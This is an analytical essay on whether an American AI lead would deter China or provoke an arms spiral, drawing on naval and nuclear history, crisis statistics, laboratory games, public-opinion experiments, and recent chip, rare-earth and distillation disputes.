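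Britain reacted far more sharply than Germany. In March 1909 ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, though it turned out to have nine. A public campaign demanded that Britain build eight new ships at once.

German leaders, for their part, feared a surprise British attack on their fleet. The Royal Navy had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 and carried off the Danish fleet, and Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, privately suggested to King Edward VII that Britain do the same to Germany. In 1905 a junior British navy minister said publicly that the fleet would strike before the enemy had read in the newspapers that war had begun. Early in 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the port of Kiel.

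British naval strength probably helped to restrain Germany during the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and it certainly helped Tirpitz to raise money for the German fleet afterwards. When Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, Britain backed France. Tirpitz advised against war because the fleet was not ready, and Germany settled for a piece of the French Congo. Tirpitz then used public anger at this retreat to ask for more ships, and in 1912 he got three extra battleships. That December he asked the Kaiser to put off any great war for eighteen months, until the Kiel Canal was wide enough for dreadnoughts.

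German building slackened around 1912 for several reasons that are hard to separate. The 1908 law had already scheduled the drop to two ships a year. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan, and the German army wanted the money. German naval spending fell from more than half of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913. Britain had also made plain that it would stay ahead. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and would build two for every ship Germany added to its plans. The next year Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10. Eyre Crowe had predicted in 1907 that certainty about Britain's lead would make the contest look hopeless, and he seems to have been at least partly right.

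Historians disagree about why the Anglo-German naval race began and whether Britain could have changed its course. Paul Kennedy treated the German fleet as a serious challenge that Britain had to answer. Volker Berghahn traced it largely to domestic politics, because Tirpitz and his allies hoped that a popular navy would strengthen the monarchy against parliament and the socialists. If Berghahn is right, neither British firmness nor British restraint would have made much difference. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert argued that Fisher's new ships had more to do with tight budgets and with France and Russia than with Germany. Matthew Seligmann replied that the Admiralty had worried about Germany for years.

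By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts in service and Germany had 17. German leaders still risked a war that Britain was likely to join. Their battle fleet spent most of that war in harbour, while their army marched on Paris, where British battleships could not stop it. A lead in one kind of weapon may therefore restrain a rival only in fighting where that weapon matters. American AI that made an invasion of Taiwan look hopeless would not necessarily discourage a cyberattack.

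### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. But it had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, with only about thirty bombers able to drop them.

Stalin began to counter-arm almost at once. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet scientists had been working on one on a small scale since 1943, with much help from spies. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of an American one. Only weeks before it was tested, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for the test was mid-1953.

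In the same years the Soviet Union cut its armed forces from about 11 million people to under 3 million. An observer who counted only soldiers would have concluded that it was disarming after the war. To see that it was racing to build nuclear weapons, the observer would have needed information about its physicists and uranium mines.

Soviet leaders also came to think worse of American aims, though they had been suspicious long before Hiroshima. In September 1946 Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, reported that the United States was seeking world supremacy. That month Stalin told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war, but his spending on a Soviet bomb suggests he took the weapon more seriously than that.

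American diplomats gained little from the atomic monopoly in negotiations. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about the bomb and refused to give way, and Byrnes went home complaining that the Russians were not scared.

Soviet behavior in crises was mixed but mostly cautious. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past an agreed deadline in 1946, then left under pressure. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. A thoroughly frightened government would hardly have done this while its opponent alone had the bomb. But Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. During the crisis the United States moved about sixty B-29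 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American nuclear monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in its use of force, because it feared starting a war. He also concluded that the monopoly made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak. If he is right, the deterrence model explains why the Soviets held back from attack, and the spiral model explains much of their other behavior. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war. His country had just lost some 27 million people, and it might have been just as cautious if America had not had the bomb.

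Others put more weight on provocation. Gar Alperovitz argued in the 1960s that American leaders had used the bomb partly to impress Moscow, and that this had helped to start the Cold War. Many historians think he overstated the motive. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko later argued that the bomb deepened the conflict whatever the Americans intended, because Stalin would not rely on anyone's promises while he lacked a bomb of his own. The evidence for provocation is only moderately strong, because the Soviet programme had begun before Hiroshima and Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb even if America had been friendly.

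The leader reacted too. Five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

Both histories show that a trailing state can arm in response as fast as it can while taking care not to start a war with the leader. But they are poor guides to the speed of an AI race. A battleship took two or three years to build, and foreign observers could count the hulls. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, whereas the gap in released AI models is now four to nine months. Battleships and bombs also had almost no civilian use, but a rival may build up its AI for commercial reasons that have nothing to do with the leader.

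### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Two cases cannot show how often strength works. Statistical studies of nuclear crises cover more cases, but the two best-known, published in the same journal in 2013, reach opposite conclusions.

Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He split the crises into pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The side with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases (54 per cent), and the side with fewer did so in 4 of 26 (15 per cent). Kroenig explained the difference by treating a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but the side with more weapons would suffer somewhat less, so it is willing to take slightly more risk.

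Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to give something up or change its behaviour. Threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. Their statistical tests showed no reliable advantage either way, and they did not conclude that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, since nuclear states may choose harder disputes. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercion because a state cannot use them to seize territory intact, and an opponent doubts that anyone would start a nuclear war over a limited demand.

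The studies' findings differ largely because they count different things. Kroenig included only pairs in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so his figures leave out the years of American monopoly, while Sechser and Fuhrmann included threats against states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig also counted a win whenever a state achieved its goals by any means, even if its goal was to keep what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only attempts to compel. Nuclear superiority could well help a state resist demands but do little to help it compel others.

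Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 52 observations are 26 pairs, and several pairs come from the same crisis. If three of the superior side's wins had gone to the inferior side, the score would have been 11 to 7 instead of 14 to 4. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. But it also had far stronger conventional forces around the island and secretly promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey, so scholars can still disagree about how much the warheads contributed.

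Neither study captures the challenges that rivals decided against because of the leader's strength. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), a report written for a US Strategic Command project, explains that a state that starts a crisis has already taken its opponent's visible strength into account. By the time the crisis begins, the leader's general deterrence has failed, and the states that its strength did restrain are missing from the data.

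The same report covers 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and tracks the challenger's first move, the defender's response, and the challenger's next move. Challengers that looked strong and opened without violence ran a lower risk of escalation. Beardsley and colleagues say the difficulty is to show strength without provoking the other side, and good faith without emboldening it. They also found that when the stakes are low, states tend to answer force with force and restraint with restraint, so escalating to end a minor dispute quickly probably won't work. The report measured strength by such things as military spending and allies, and does not show that an advantage in one technology would have the same effect. Still, its finding about strong, nonviolent challengers fits an AI lead better than the nuclear studies do, because a state can hold a lead without making threats.

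### Arms races in the laboratory

Experimenters can give one player a lead at random and see what changes, which historians cannot do. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had 228 students at an Australian university play in pairs for real money. In each of twelve rounds, both players earned a few dollars and could buy a "rocket" (called a token in the students' instructions) for one dollar. Either could also pay $1.50 to strike, in any of those rounds or in a thirteenth. A player with more rockets could strike safely, and the victim lost everything earned so far and nine-tenths of all later earnings. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both.

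Nobody could make money by striking, and two players who cared only about money would never have bought a rocket. Even so, one player struck in 13 of the 29 pairs that started level, or 45 per cent. In another group, one player began with half a rocket, so the two could never be equal. A player struck in 21 of those 30 pairs, or 70 per cent.

In the unequal pairs, the player who had started ahead launched 17 of the 21 strikes, nine of them in the first round. The other four came from players who had started behind and overtaken an opponent who neither armed nor attacked. Fifteen of the 21 strikes happened when the gap was at its narrowest, half a rocket, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. These results agree with the race models in which a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one, and with Burdette and Demelash's suggestion that a leader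 may attack to keep its monopoly.

Unequal pairs also bought far fewer weapons, spending an average of $2.43 per player, compared with $7.22 in pairs that started equal. This was partly because early strikes ended many of the races, but even the unequal pairs that stayed peaceful spent only $3.17. A lead therefore reduced counter-arming but raised the risk of attack.

When players could not see each other's rockets, strikes occurred in only 3 of 29 pairs. Players still bought about as many rockets as before, but nobody could be sure that an attack was safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had found in their model that a technology race is usually safer when capabilities are openly known. Both results may be right, because the model dealt with accidents caused by haste and the experiment with deliberate attacks. If so, a government that reveals its AI capabilities to calm a race could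 make a first strike easier to plan.

Trade also helped. When unequal partners could also bargain over seven dollars in every round, the strike rate fell from 70 to 27 per cent, but spending on rockets hardly changed.

In this game, half a rocket let its owner destroy the other player without any risk of retaliation. That is a decisive strategic advantage, very different from today's gap between American and Chinese models. The level pairs are more like two nuclear powers, and for them the danger came mainly when one side fell behind. One player got ahead in 17 of the level pairs, and 13 of those 17 ended in a strike, nine at the first opportunity.

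In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested whether players who mean no harm can reassure each other. They used a two-round game that Andrew Kydd developed from his work on the spiral model. The payoffs made some of the 321 subjects "benign", so they earned most when both sides cooperated, and others "hostile", so they earned most by exploiting a partner. Each player knew only the odds that the other was benign. The first-round stakes varied, while the second-round stakes stayed the same.

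Kydd had argued that two benign players, however little they trust each other, can always find a first gesture that is risky enough to be convincing but safe enough to make. The experiment supported this reasoning. Benign players made under 60 per cent of the cooperative gestures at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, but few benign players were willing to make a gesture that risky. They cooperated with each other most often at stakes in between.

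Cooperation was still much rarer than Kydd's theory implies. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at the middling stakes that should have favoured cooperation most. A well-chosen gesture could not fully overcome the low initial trust. If Chinese and American leaders start with as little trust as those players, a modest concession on chips or inspections may do some good without changing the relationship.

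Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, ran a laboratory test of Fearon's claim that states fight because a rising power cannot make a binding promise to behave well later. According to HKU's summary of the research, *Professor Kai QUEK*, this inability sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference. In another of Quek's experiments, players with strong resolve were more willing to burn money to prove it, but their opponents backed down less often than the resolved players expected. A leading state may similarly overestimate how much its expensive AI programme impresses a rival.

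### Surveys of Chinese and American citizens

Unlike students who play games for a few dollars, Chinese and American citizens have feelings about each other's countries, and several teams have surveyed them.

The security dilemma has a psychological side, in which people see their own country's military moves as defensive and the other country's similar moves as threatening. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) looked for this pattern with matching survey experiments in both countries, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They also tried to weaken it by prompting respondents to think about one of four things that theorists expect to calm such fears: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the four readily reduced the sense of threat.

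The experiment shows that it is hard to talk people out of their fears, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to calm a rival by explaining that an AI programme is defensive. It is less informative about whether a real change in policy would work, because a survey prompt is a very weak form of reassurance. Respondents read a few sentences, whereas Jervis argued that states would actually build defensive weapons and that rivals would see the difference over many years.

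In 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States to test a popular remedy for the spiral, which is to look at the situation from the rival's perspective. According to *Research*, Kertzer's annotated list of his papers, they found security dilemma thinking in both publics, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Taking the rival's perspective changed what people wanted their government to do, but often pushed them towards escalation. The effect depended on what they already believed about the rival. Imagining the view from Beijing may make someone more accommodating if they think China is frightened, but someone who thinks China is hostile imagines a hostile plan in more detail.

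Psychologists have seen the same effect outside politics. *From Glue to Gasoline* reports experiments in which taking another person's perspective encouraged good behaviour between partners but made competitors more competitive. People who imagined a rival's thoughts became more willing to act unethically, to avoid being exploited first.

People may also guess wrong about what others fear. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) surveyed 839 Americans about climate change and illegal immigration. Half rated nine ways these issues might harm them, and the other half tried to guess what worried people had said. Guessers did better than chance only if they also thought the issue dangerous, though those who did not share the worry seemed to be trying. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help. The subjects were fellow citizens with no reason to deceive one another,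 so guessing a foreign government's fears should be harder. An American official who sees nothing frightening in an American AI lead would probably struggle to work out what Chinese officials fear about it.

For these reasons Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, recommends that officials seek evidence of a rival's views rather than imagine them. Abbe also notes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be becoming more negative too. If the leader is the less suspicious of the two, it will tend to underestimate how threatening its lead looks to its rival.

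American threats can also make it harder for a Chinese leader to hold back. In 2015 Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in China to imagine that their leader had made concessions in a territorial crisis. Some were told nothing more. Others read that the leader had chosen economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the harm that conflict would do to the country's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. Approval was higher in each of these cases than among people told only about the concessions. It was lower than in that group when the leader had backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and people with hawkish views.

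The result, which Quek and Johnston published in 2018, counts against a policy of compelling China by threats. It counts much less against a lead that the United States does not use to make threats. A Chinese leader who decided that American drones had made an invasion of Taiwan too risky could call off the plan and talk about economic development. The same leader would face more opposition at home if an American president had publicly demanded the retreat.

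According to HKU, Quek and John Koo found in a later experiment, during the US-China trade war, that a Chinese government could make de-escalation more popular by presenting it as a win. But this benefit could be undone if the American government also claimed a win, even if the United States had backed down. American officials who boasted that their AI had forced China to retreat might therefore make the next retreat less likely.

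### Why a powerful state may see more threats

Most of this evidence concerns how a trailing state views the leader, but a spiral also depends on how the leader views the trailing state. In the article *The Damocles Delusion*, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues that a country well ahead of its rivals will worry more about them, because feeling powerful leads people to imagine threats. Pomeroy thinks the dangers such a country sees are more often imagined than real.

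The argument comes from psychological research on people in positions of authority. People who feel powerful pay less attention to others and trust their gut feelings more. In foreign policy, gut feelings tend to exaggerate danger because they rest on stereotypes, anger, and existing beliefs about the enemy.

In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was about to get nuclear weapons. All were told that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually attacking with them. Some read that their own country was much stronger and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the programme, while the others read that the two countries were about equal and that the chance was 10 per cent. Those who imagined leading the stronger country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and were more willing to attack by about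 the same amount. The effect on willingness to attack was larger among people who already thought that foreign countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

In May 2024 Pomeroy ran a similar experiment with 1,434 American adults, adding a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Compared with that group, people in the strong country were slightly more inclined to think the neighbour had aggressive aims, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. Their support for an attack was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale.

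The second number is weaker evidence of fear than it looks. Someone who reads that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of working has a good reason to prefer it to one that will probably fail, even if they are no more afraid. The same objection applies to part of Pomeroy's explanation. One sign of gut thinking in the study was agreement that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later, and a high chance of success makes that opinion more sensible. The ratings of threat and hostile aims are harder to explain this way, but those effects were small.

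Pomeroy also studied people closer to power. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. In a computer analysis of some 142 million words of American government records from the Cold War, officials' references to American strength appeared closer to words for a foreign threat than their references to American weakness did. These are only correlations. For instance, an official who wants a larger budget has reasons to mention both American strength and foreign danger. Earlier experiments by other researchers had mixed results, and in one, people in the stronger country saw less military threat.

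If Pomeroy is right, an American AI lead might make American officials more alarmed by each new Chinese model, and the United States would push harder when it was safest. The naval scare of 1909 fits this pattern, since Britain was well ahead and still overestimated German shipbuilding by almost a factor of two. The American decision to build a hydrogen bomb also fits, though that alarm had a real basis, because the first Soviet atomic test had ended the American nuclear monopoly.

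Alarmed officials may also choose the wrong model of their rival. Kertzer, Pomeroy and Brian Rathbun argue that people instinctively favour the deterrence model, while slower and more careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence includes a study of Ronald Reagan and an experiment in which people had to decide under time pressure. The instinct can be right, and would have served Britain well against Hitler, but if American officials feel sure that only firmness will restrain China, their certainty is not in itself evidence about China.

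### From citizens to leaders

The few people who decide whether to start a crash programme or blockade an island have advisers, secret intelligence and long experience. Political scientists have therefore often doubted that surveys of the public reveal much about them.

Kertzer collected 162 comparisons of how political elites and the public responded to the same experimental treatment, and found that scholars overstate how differently the two decide. Many of the differences in their opinions came from the elites' demographic makeup, not from special expertise in foreign policy. Advisers do not reliably correct a leader's mistakes either. In three large experiments, groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish policies. In another experiment, groups initially gave a higher estimate of an opponent's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when they received new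 information.

Advisers can pull a leader in either direction. A study of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 found that conflict became more likely as hawks came to dominate the debate. This supports Glaser's argument that a rival's behaviour can affect a state's policy by changing who wins the debate at home. It also means that the average response of thousands of citizens could be a bad guide to how a government will act when only a handful of people decide.

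That problem is worse for China, because researchers have run matched experiments on elites mostly in countries where politicians will answer questions. Nobody has tested how Xi Jinping and his circle respond to news of an American AI lead. Chinese public opinion may limit what they can do in a visible crisis over territory. It is less likely to limit how much they spend on chips or what they tell spies to steal, since they can decide both without public debate. Respondents to the surveys in China and the United States judged military moves, territorial disputes and nuclear weapons, not AI. They could easily recognise those threats as dangerous. A new language model, which many of them might use at work the next day, could frighten them less or for quite different reasons.

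## How to tell the models apart, and what the US–China record shows

When one state pulls ahead in AI, a frightened rival will probably arm, and so will an expansionist rival that hopes to catch up. A rival's buildup alone is therefore poor evidence for either model.

Suppose an American analyst thinks China is equally likely to be a security seeker or an expansionist state. The analyst expects that, after an American advance, a frightened security seeker would enlarge its AI programme 90 per cent of the time and an expansionist state 80 per cent of the time. News of a larger Chinese programme then raises the chance that China is a security seeker only from 50 per cent to 53. A new demand after an American concession would be much more informative. If an expansionist state would make one 70 per cent of the time and a security seeker 20 per cent, a new demand would lower the chance that China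 is a security seeker from 50 per cent to 22. These numbers are invented, but in general an analyst should look for actions that one kind of state is much more likely to take than the other.

### Glaser on recognising a security dilemma

In *Fear Factor: How to Know When You're in a Security Dilemma* (2024), Glaser starts his diagnosis of the United States and China with their circumstances. As in 2011, he thinks that the Pacific and nuclear weapons keep both homelands safe, and he adds that the two countries are roughly equal in power. He concludes that the security dilemma between the homelands is mild and that the two should have little difficulty avoiding a competition over security. On this reasoning, American language models give Chinese officials little cause for fear unless the models threaten China's nuclear forces.

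Glaser also asks what a rival would do if it were sure that its adversary wanted only security. A pure security seeker would relax, but a state that is both greedy and insecure would still be prone to aggression. No government can make a rival that certain, but a real concession comes closest, so the rival's response to one is very informative about which kind of state it is.

A government that overlooks a rival's insecurity will read every threatening act as greed. Glaser's example is the "pivot to Asia", in which the Obama administration moved more American forces to the region because China's were growing. China thought the forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes, so it took the extra ones as a sign of hostility. Similarly, an AI leader that is already far ahead in chips and tries to extend its lead will find it hard to persuade its rival that it only wants to be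 safe.

Taiwan is the exception to Glaser's mild diagnosis. China regards using force to achieve unification as a matter of its own security, while the United States rejects using force to settle the dispute. Glaser says the dispute is, strictly speaking, over the political status quo, and that a security dilemma makes it worse. Even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan would alarm China, because they could make the island more willing to declare independence. Chinese landing ships are poor evidence of which model fits, because Beijing would call them defensive and Washington would call them expansionist.

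### Observations that separate the models

Glaser does not give a checklist. The table below builds one from his argument and from the premises of the two models.

| What to observe | Deterrence model predicts | Spiral model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's effort as the gap widens | Effort falls, or the rival puts off its plans | Effort rises |
| What follows a concession by the leader | New demands, perhaps with new threats | Less effort, milder language or a concession in return |
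| What the response protects | Mainly the rival's ability to coerce or seize | Mainly the rival's own deterrent and supplies |
| What officials and experts write about the leader before and after a move | They revise their view of its strength or resolve, but not of its aims | They come to see its aims as more hostile |
| When the rival's programme began | Before the move, and it slows once the leader stands firm | After the move, or it speeds up soon afterwards |

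Money, staff and official priority are better measures of China's effort than the quality of its AI models, because export controls can reduce the number of advanced chips China has even while its government spends more to obtain them. A concession is a fair test of Jervis's models only if it lasts long enough for the rival to act on it and the rival did not extract it by a threat.

Officials' language has to be compared over time, because each government already speaks harshly of the other. Abbe notes that American officials call China the "pacing threat" and that the Chinese government calls the United States the "strong enemy". Each describes the other as expansionist. In 1961, after a visit to the Soviet Union, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner reported that the Russians' distorted picture of America was curiously similar to the American picture of Russia. One more hostile speech is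 therefore weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if Chinese experts began telling each other something different just after an American move.

According to the research that Abbe reviews, Americans tend to explain ambiguous behaviour by a person's character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. If this carries over to foreign policy, an American analyst may decide that China is expansionist before considering what it was reacting to.

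Dates can rule out some claims. In the summer of 2021, researchers studying satellite photographs found that China was building hundreds of new missile silos. New silos help protect a deterrent, which is the kind of response the spiral model predicts. But they came before the main chip controls and ChatGPT, so they cannot be a response to either. They may be a response to American missile defences or other weapons.

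### Commerce, industrial policy and domestic politics

Chinese AI spending may also have causes that neither model covers. Companies invest in AI because they expect to make money. One check is to compare Chinese companies with similar ones in Japan or France, which have no reason to fear an American attack. If AI spending grows as fast relative to sales in those companies as in the Chinese ones, the expectation of profit is enough to explain the Chinese figures, without fear or ambition. But when a company buys a worse chip at home although it could legally buy a better one abroad, profit is a poor explanation, and the government has probably intervened.

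It is harder to tell whether China's industrial policy is a reaction to the United States. The Chinese state has also subsidised solar panels and electric cars, and in 2017 it set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Support can count as a response to a later American move only if it exceeds what such plans already promised. To measure that excess, an analyst would need the budgets from before and after the move and the growth that officials had already scheduled.

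If Chinese spending jumps with each five-year plan regardless of what Washington does, the plan is a more likely cause than American policy. But Glaser's argument about factions means that foreign and domestic causes can work together. An American move may matter because it helps one ministry win an argument over money, in which case both explanations are partly right.

### The chip controls of October 2022

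The United States announced its chip controls on 7 October 2022. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that in some technologies America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". America had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Chinese leaders thus had a policy that widened the gap and a statement that Washington intended this.

China's chip effort grew after the October 2022 controls, but it had been growing already. The state's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was about 15 per cent above the 300 billion or so that growth at the earlier rate would have produced. This is a very rough estimate from three figures, and some of the earlier growth may have been a response to the United States, which had acted against ZTE in 2018 and Huawei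 in 2019. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the fund's size in 2024 was due to causes older than the controls. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had also begun making fairly advanced chips before October 2022.

Part of the rise can be explained without a theory of international relations. A company that can no longer buy from Nvidia has to buy from another supplier, however it feels about the United States. The controls thus gave Huawei customers it might not have won otherwise, and their orders helped pay for better Chinese chips.

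China's rhetoric about American aims became harsher. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese leaders had usually avoided naming the United States so directly. But the two countries had also quarreled over other things, including the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan and a Chinese balloon that the United States shot down, so the chip controls explain only some of the change.

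China's early responses were mostly attempts to protect its own supply. It complained to the World Trade Organization and put more money into domestic chips. But in July 2023 it also put pressure on other countries by announcing that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would need licences from August.

The episode fits the spiral model better than the deterrence model, both in China's counter-arming and in its opinion of the United States. It does not test whether the controls deterred an attack, since China did not attack Taiwan before or after them. A supporter of the deterrence model could also object that the controls had too many gaps to count as firm. For a year Nvidia could legally sell China slightly modified chips, and DeepSeek trained a well-known model on them. Glaser similarly argues that NATO, by raising the possibility of Ukrainian membership without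 granting it, may have made Russia feel insecure without deterring an invasion. If the United States announces that it wants the largest possible lead but leaves gaps in its controls, it risks the same result.

### China's rare-earth controls of 2025

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. On 4 April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven of them, two days after President Trump announced very high tariffs on most countries. Judging by the timing, China was responding to the tariffs rather than to any AI lead. It cannot have been responding to that month's American restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, which came a few days later.

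China went much further on 9 October, when it extended its controls to five more metals. It also claimed authority over some goods foreign companies made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, and said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

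The speed of China's reply looks like a spiral, and so does the American response. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. The Pentagon had already bought a stake in an American rare-earth producer after the April controls, a form of counter-arming by the leader. But China's new rules went well beyond protecting its own industry. They gave Chinese officials leverage over chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe. Under the deterrence model, an expansionist state would want such leverage.

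The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its latest measure for a year. Hawks in each country could say the other side had backed down, China when Trump threatened tariffs and America when it risked losing its supply of magnets, and both could be partly right. China trails in AI but leads in rare earths, so this is also a case of the trailing state deterring the leader with its strength in another area.

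The episode escalated as the spiral model predicts, but the two sides settled only after each had shown that it could hurt the other, which fits the deterrence model. The episode is weak evidence about the effects of an AI lead, because tariffs and trade restrictions set it off.

### Looser controls on the H20 and H200

The United States has twice relaxed its chip controls in a way that tests how China reacts to a concession. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American rules. Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

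The deterrence model predicts that China would ask for more, and there is some evidence that it did. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need. Two months later China imposed its sweeping rare-earth rules. But states in trade talks usually ask for several things at once, and the American rule on subsidiaries came between the two events. The H200 decision came less than six weeks after the October truce, so Chinese officials had some reason to believe their threat had worked.

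The spiral model predicts that China would relax and make less effort to replace American chips, but China did not. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged companies not to buy it. More than a year later, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

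Commercial motives don't easily explain this, because executives at leading Chinese AI companies have complained of a shortage of computing power and so had good reason to want the H200. Government pressure is a more likely cause, and it could come from either fear or industrial ambition. Fear is plausible because dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage. The United States had banned sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within four months, and it could do the same with the H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave China more reason for suspicion in July 2025, when he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

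The concessions were also poor signals of good intentions. Both chips were weaker than Nvidia's best, and the US government wanted a share of the revenue. By Kydd's reasoning, a gesture that serves the leader's own interests does little to show that it is harmless. Then on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

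Neither model in its simple form fits well. A frightened state should have welcomed the chips, and an expansionist state should have bought as many as it could to add to its power. China's reluctance to buy makes most sense if its leaders expect the United States to cut them off again whatever it offers now. That fits the spiral model, in which distrust outlasts a concession, but a long-standing wish for an independent chip industry would have much the same effect. A US guarantee of supplies for several years would help to separate the two explanations, because China should then buy more if it feared another ban but would still hold back if it were set on building its own industry.

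### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models (training on their outputs) on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

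Chinese companies were using American models in this way long before the accusation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so the practice cannot be a response to the events of 2026. Its motive is hard to identify, because a frightened state and an expansionist one would both want their companies to copy a leader's models, and a company with no political aims would do it to save money. Companies elsewhere also distil models, so commercial motives alone may explain it.

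China's side of the episode fits both models, so it doesn't favor either one. The episode is better evidence of how the United States, as the leader, thinks. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In the spiral model, a government attributes a rival's progress to the rival's bad character. The American view fits that pattern, though the accusation could still be true.

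The relevant evidence would be China's next move. If Beijing told its companies to stop, firmness would have worked on this narrow point. If Beijing closed China's own models to foreigners and paid for more computing power, the accusation would have provoked it. An unchanged policy would suggest that the companies' commercial interests mattered more than the accusation.

### The "super intelligence" dialogue and Shenzhen

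American and Chinese officials still discussed AI during trade consultations less than two weeks after the accusation, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's State Council still called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Chinese statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

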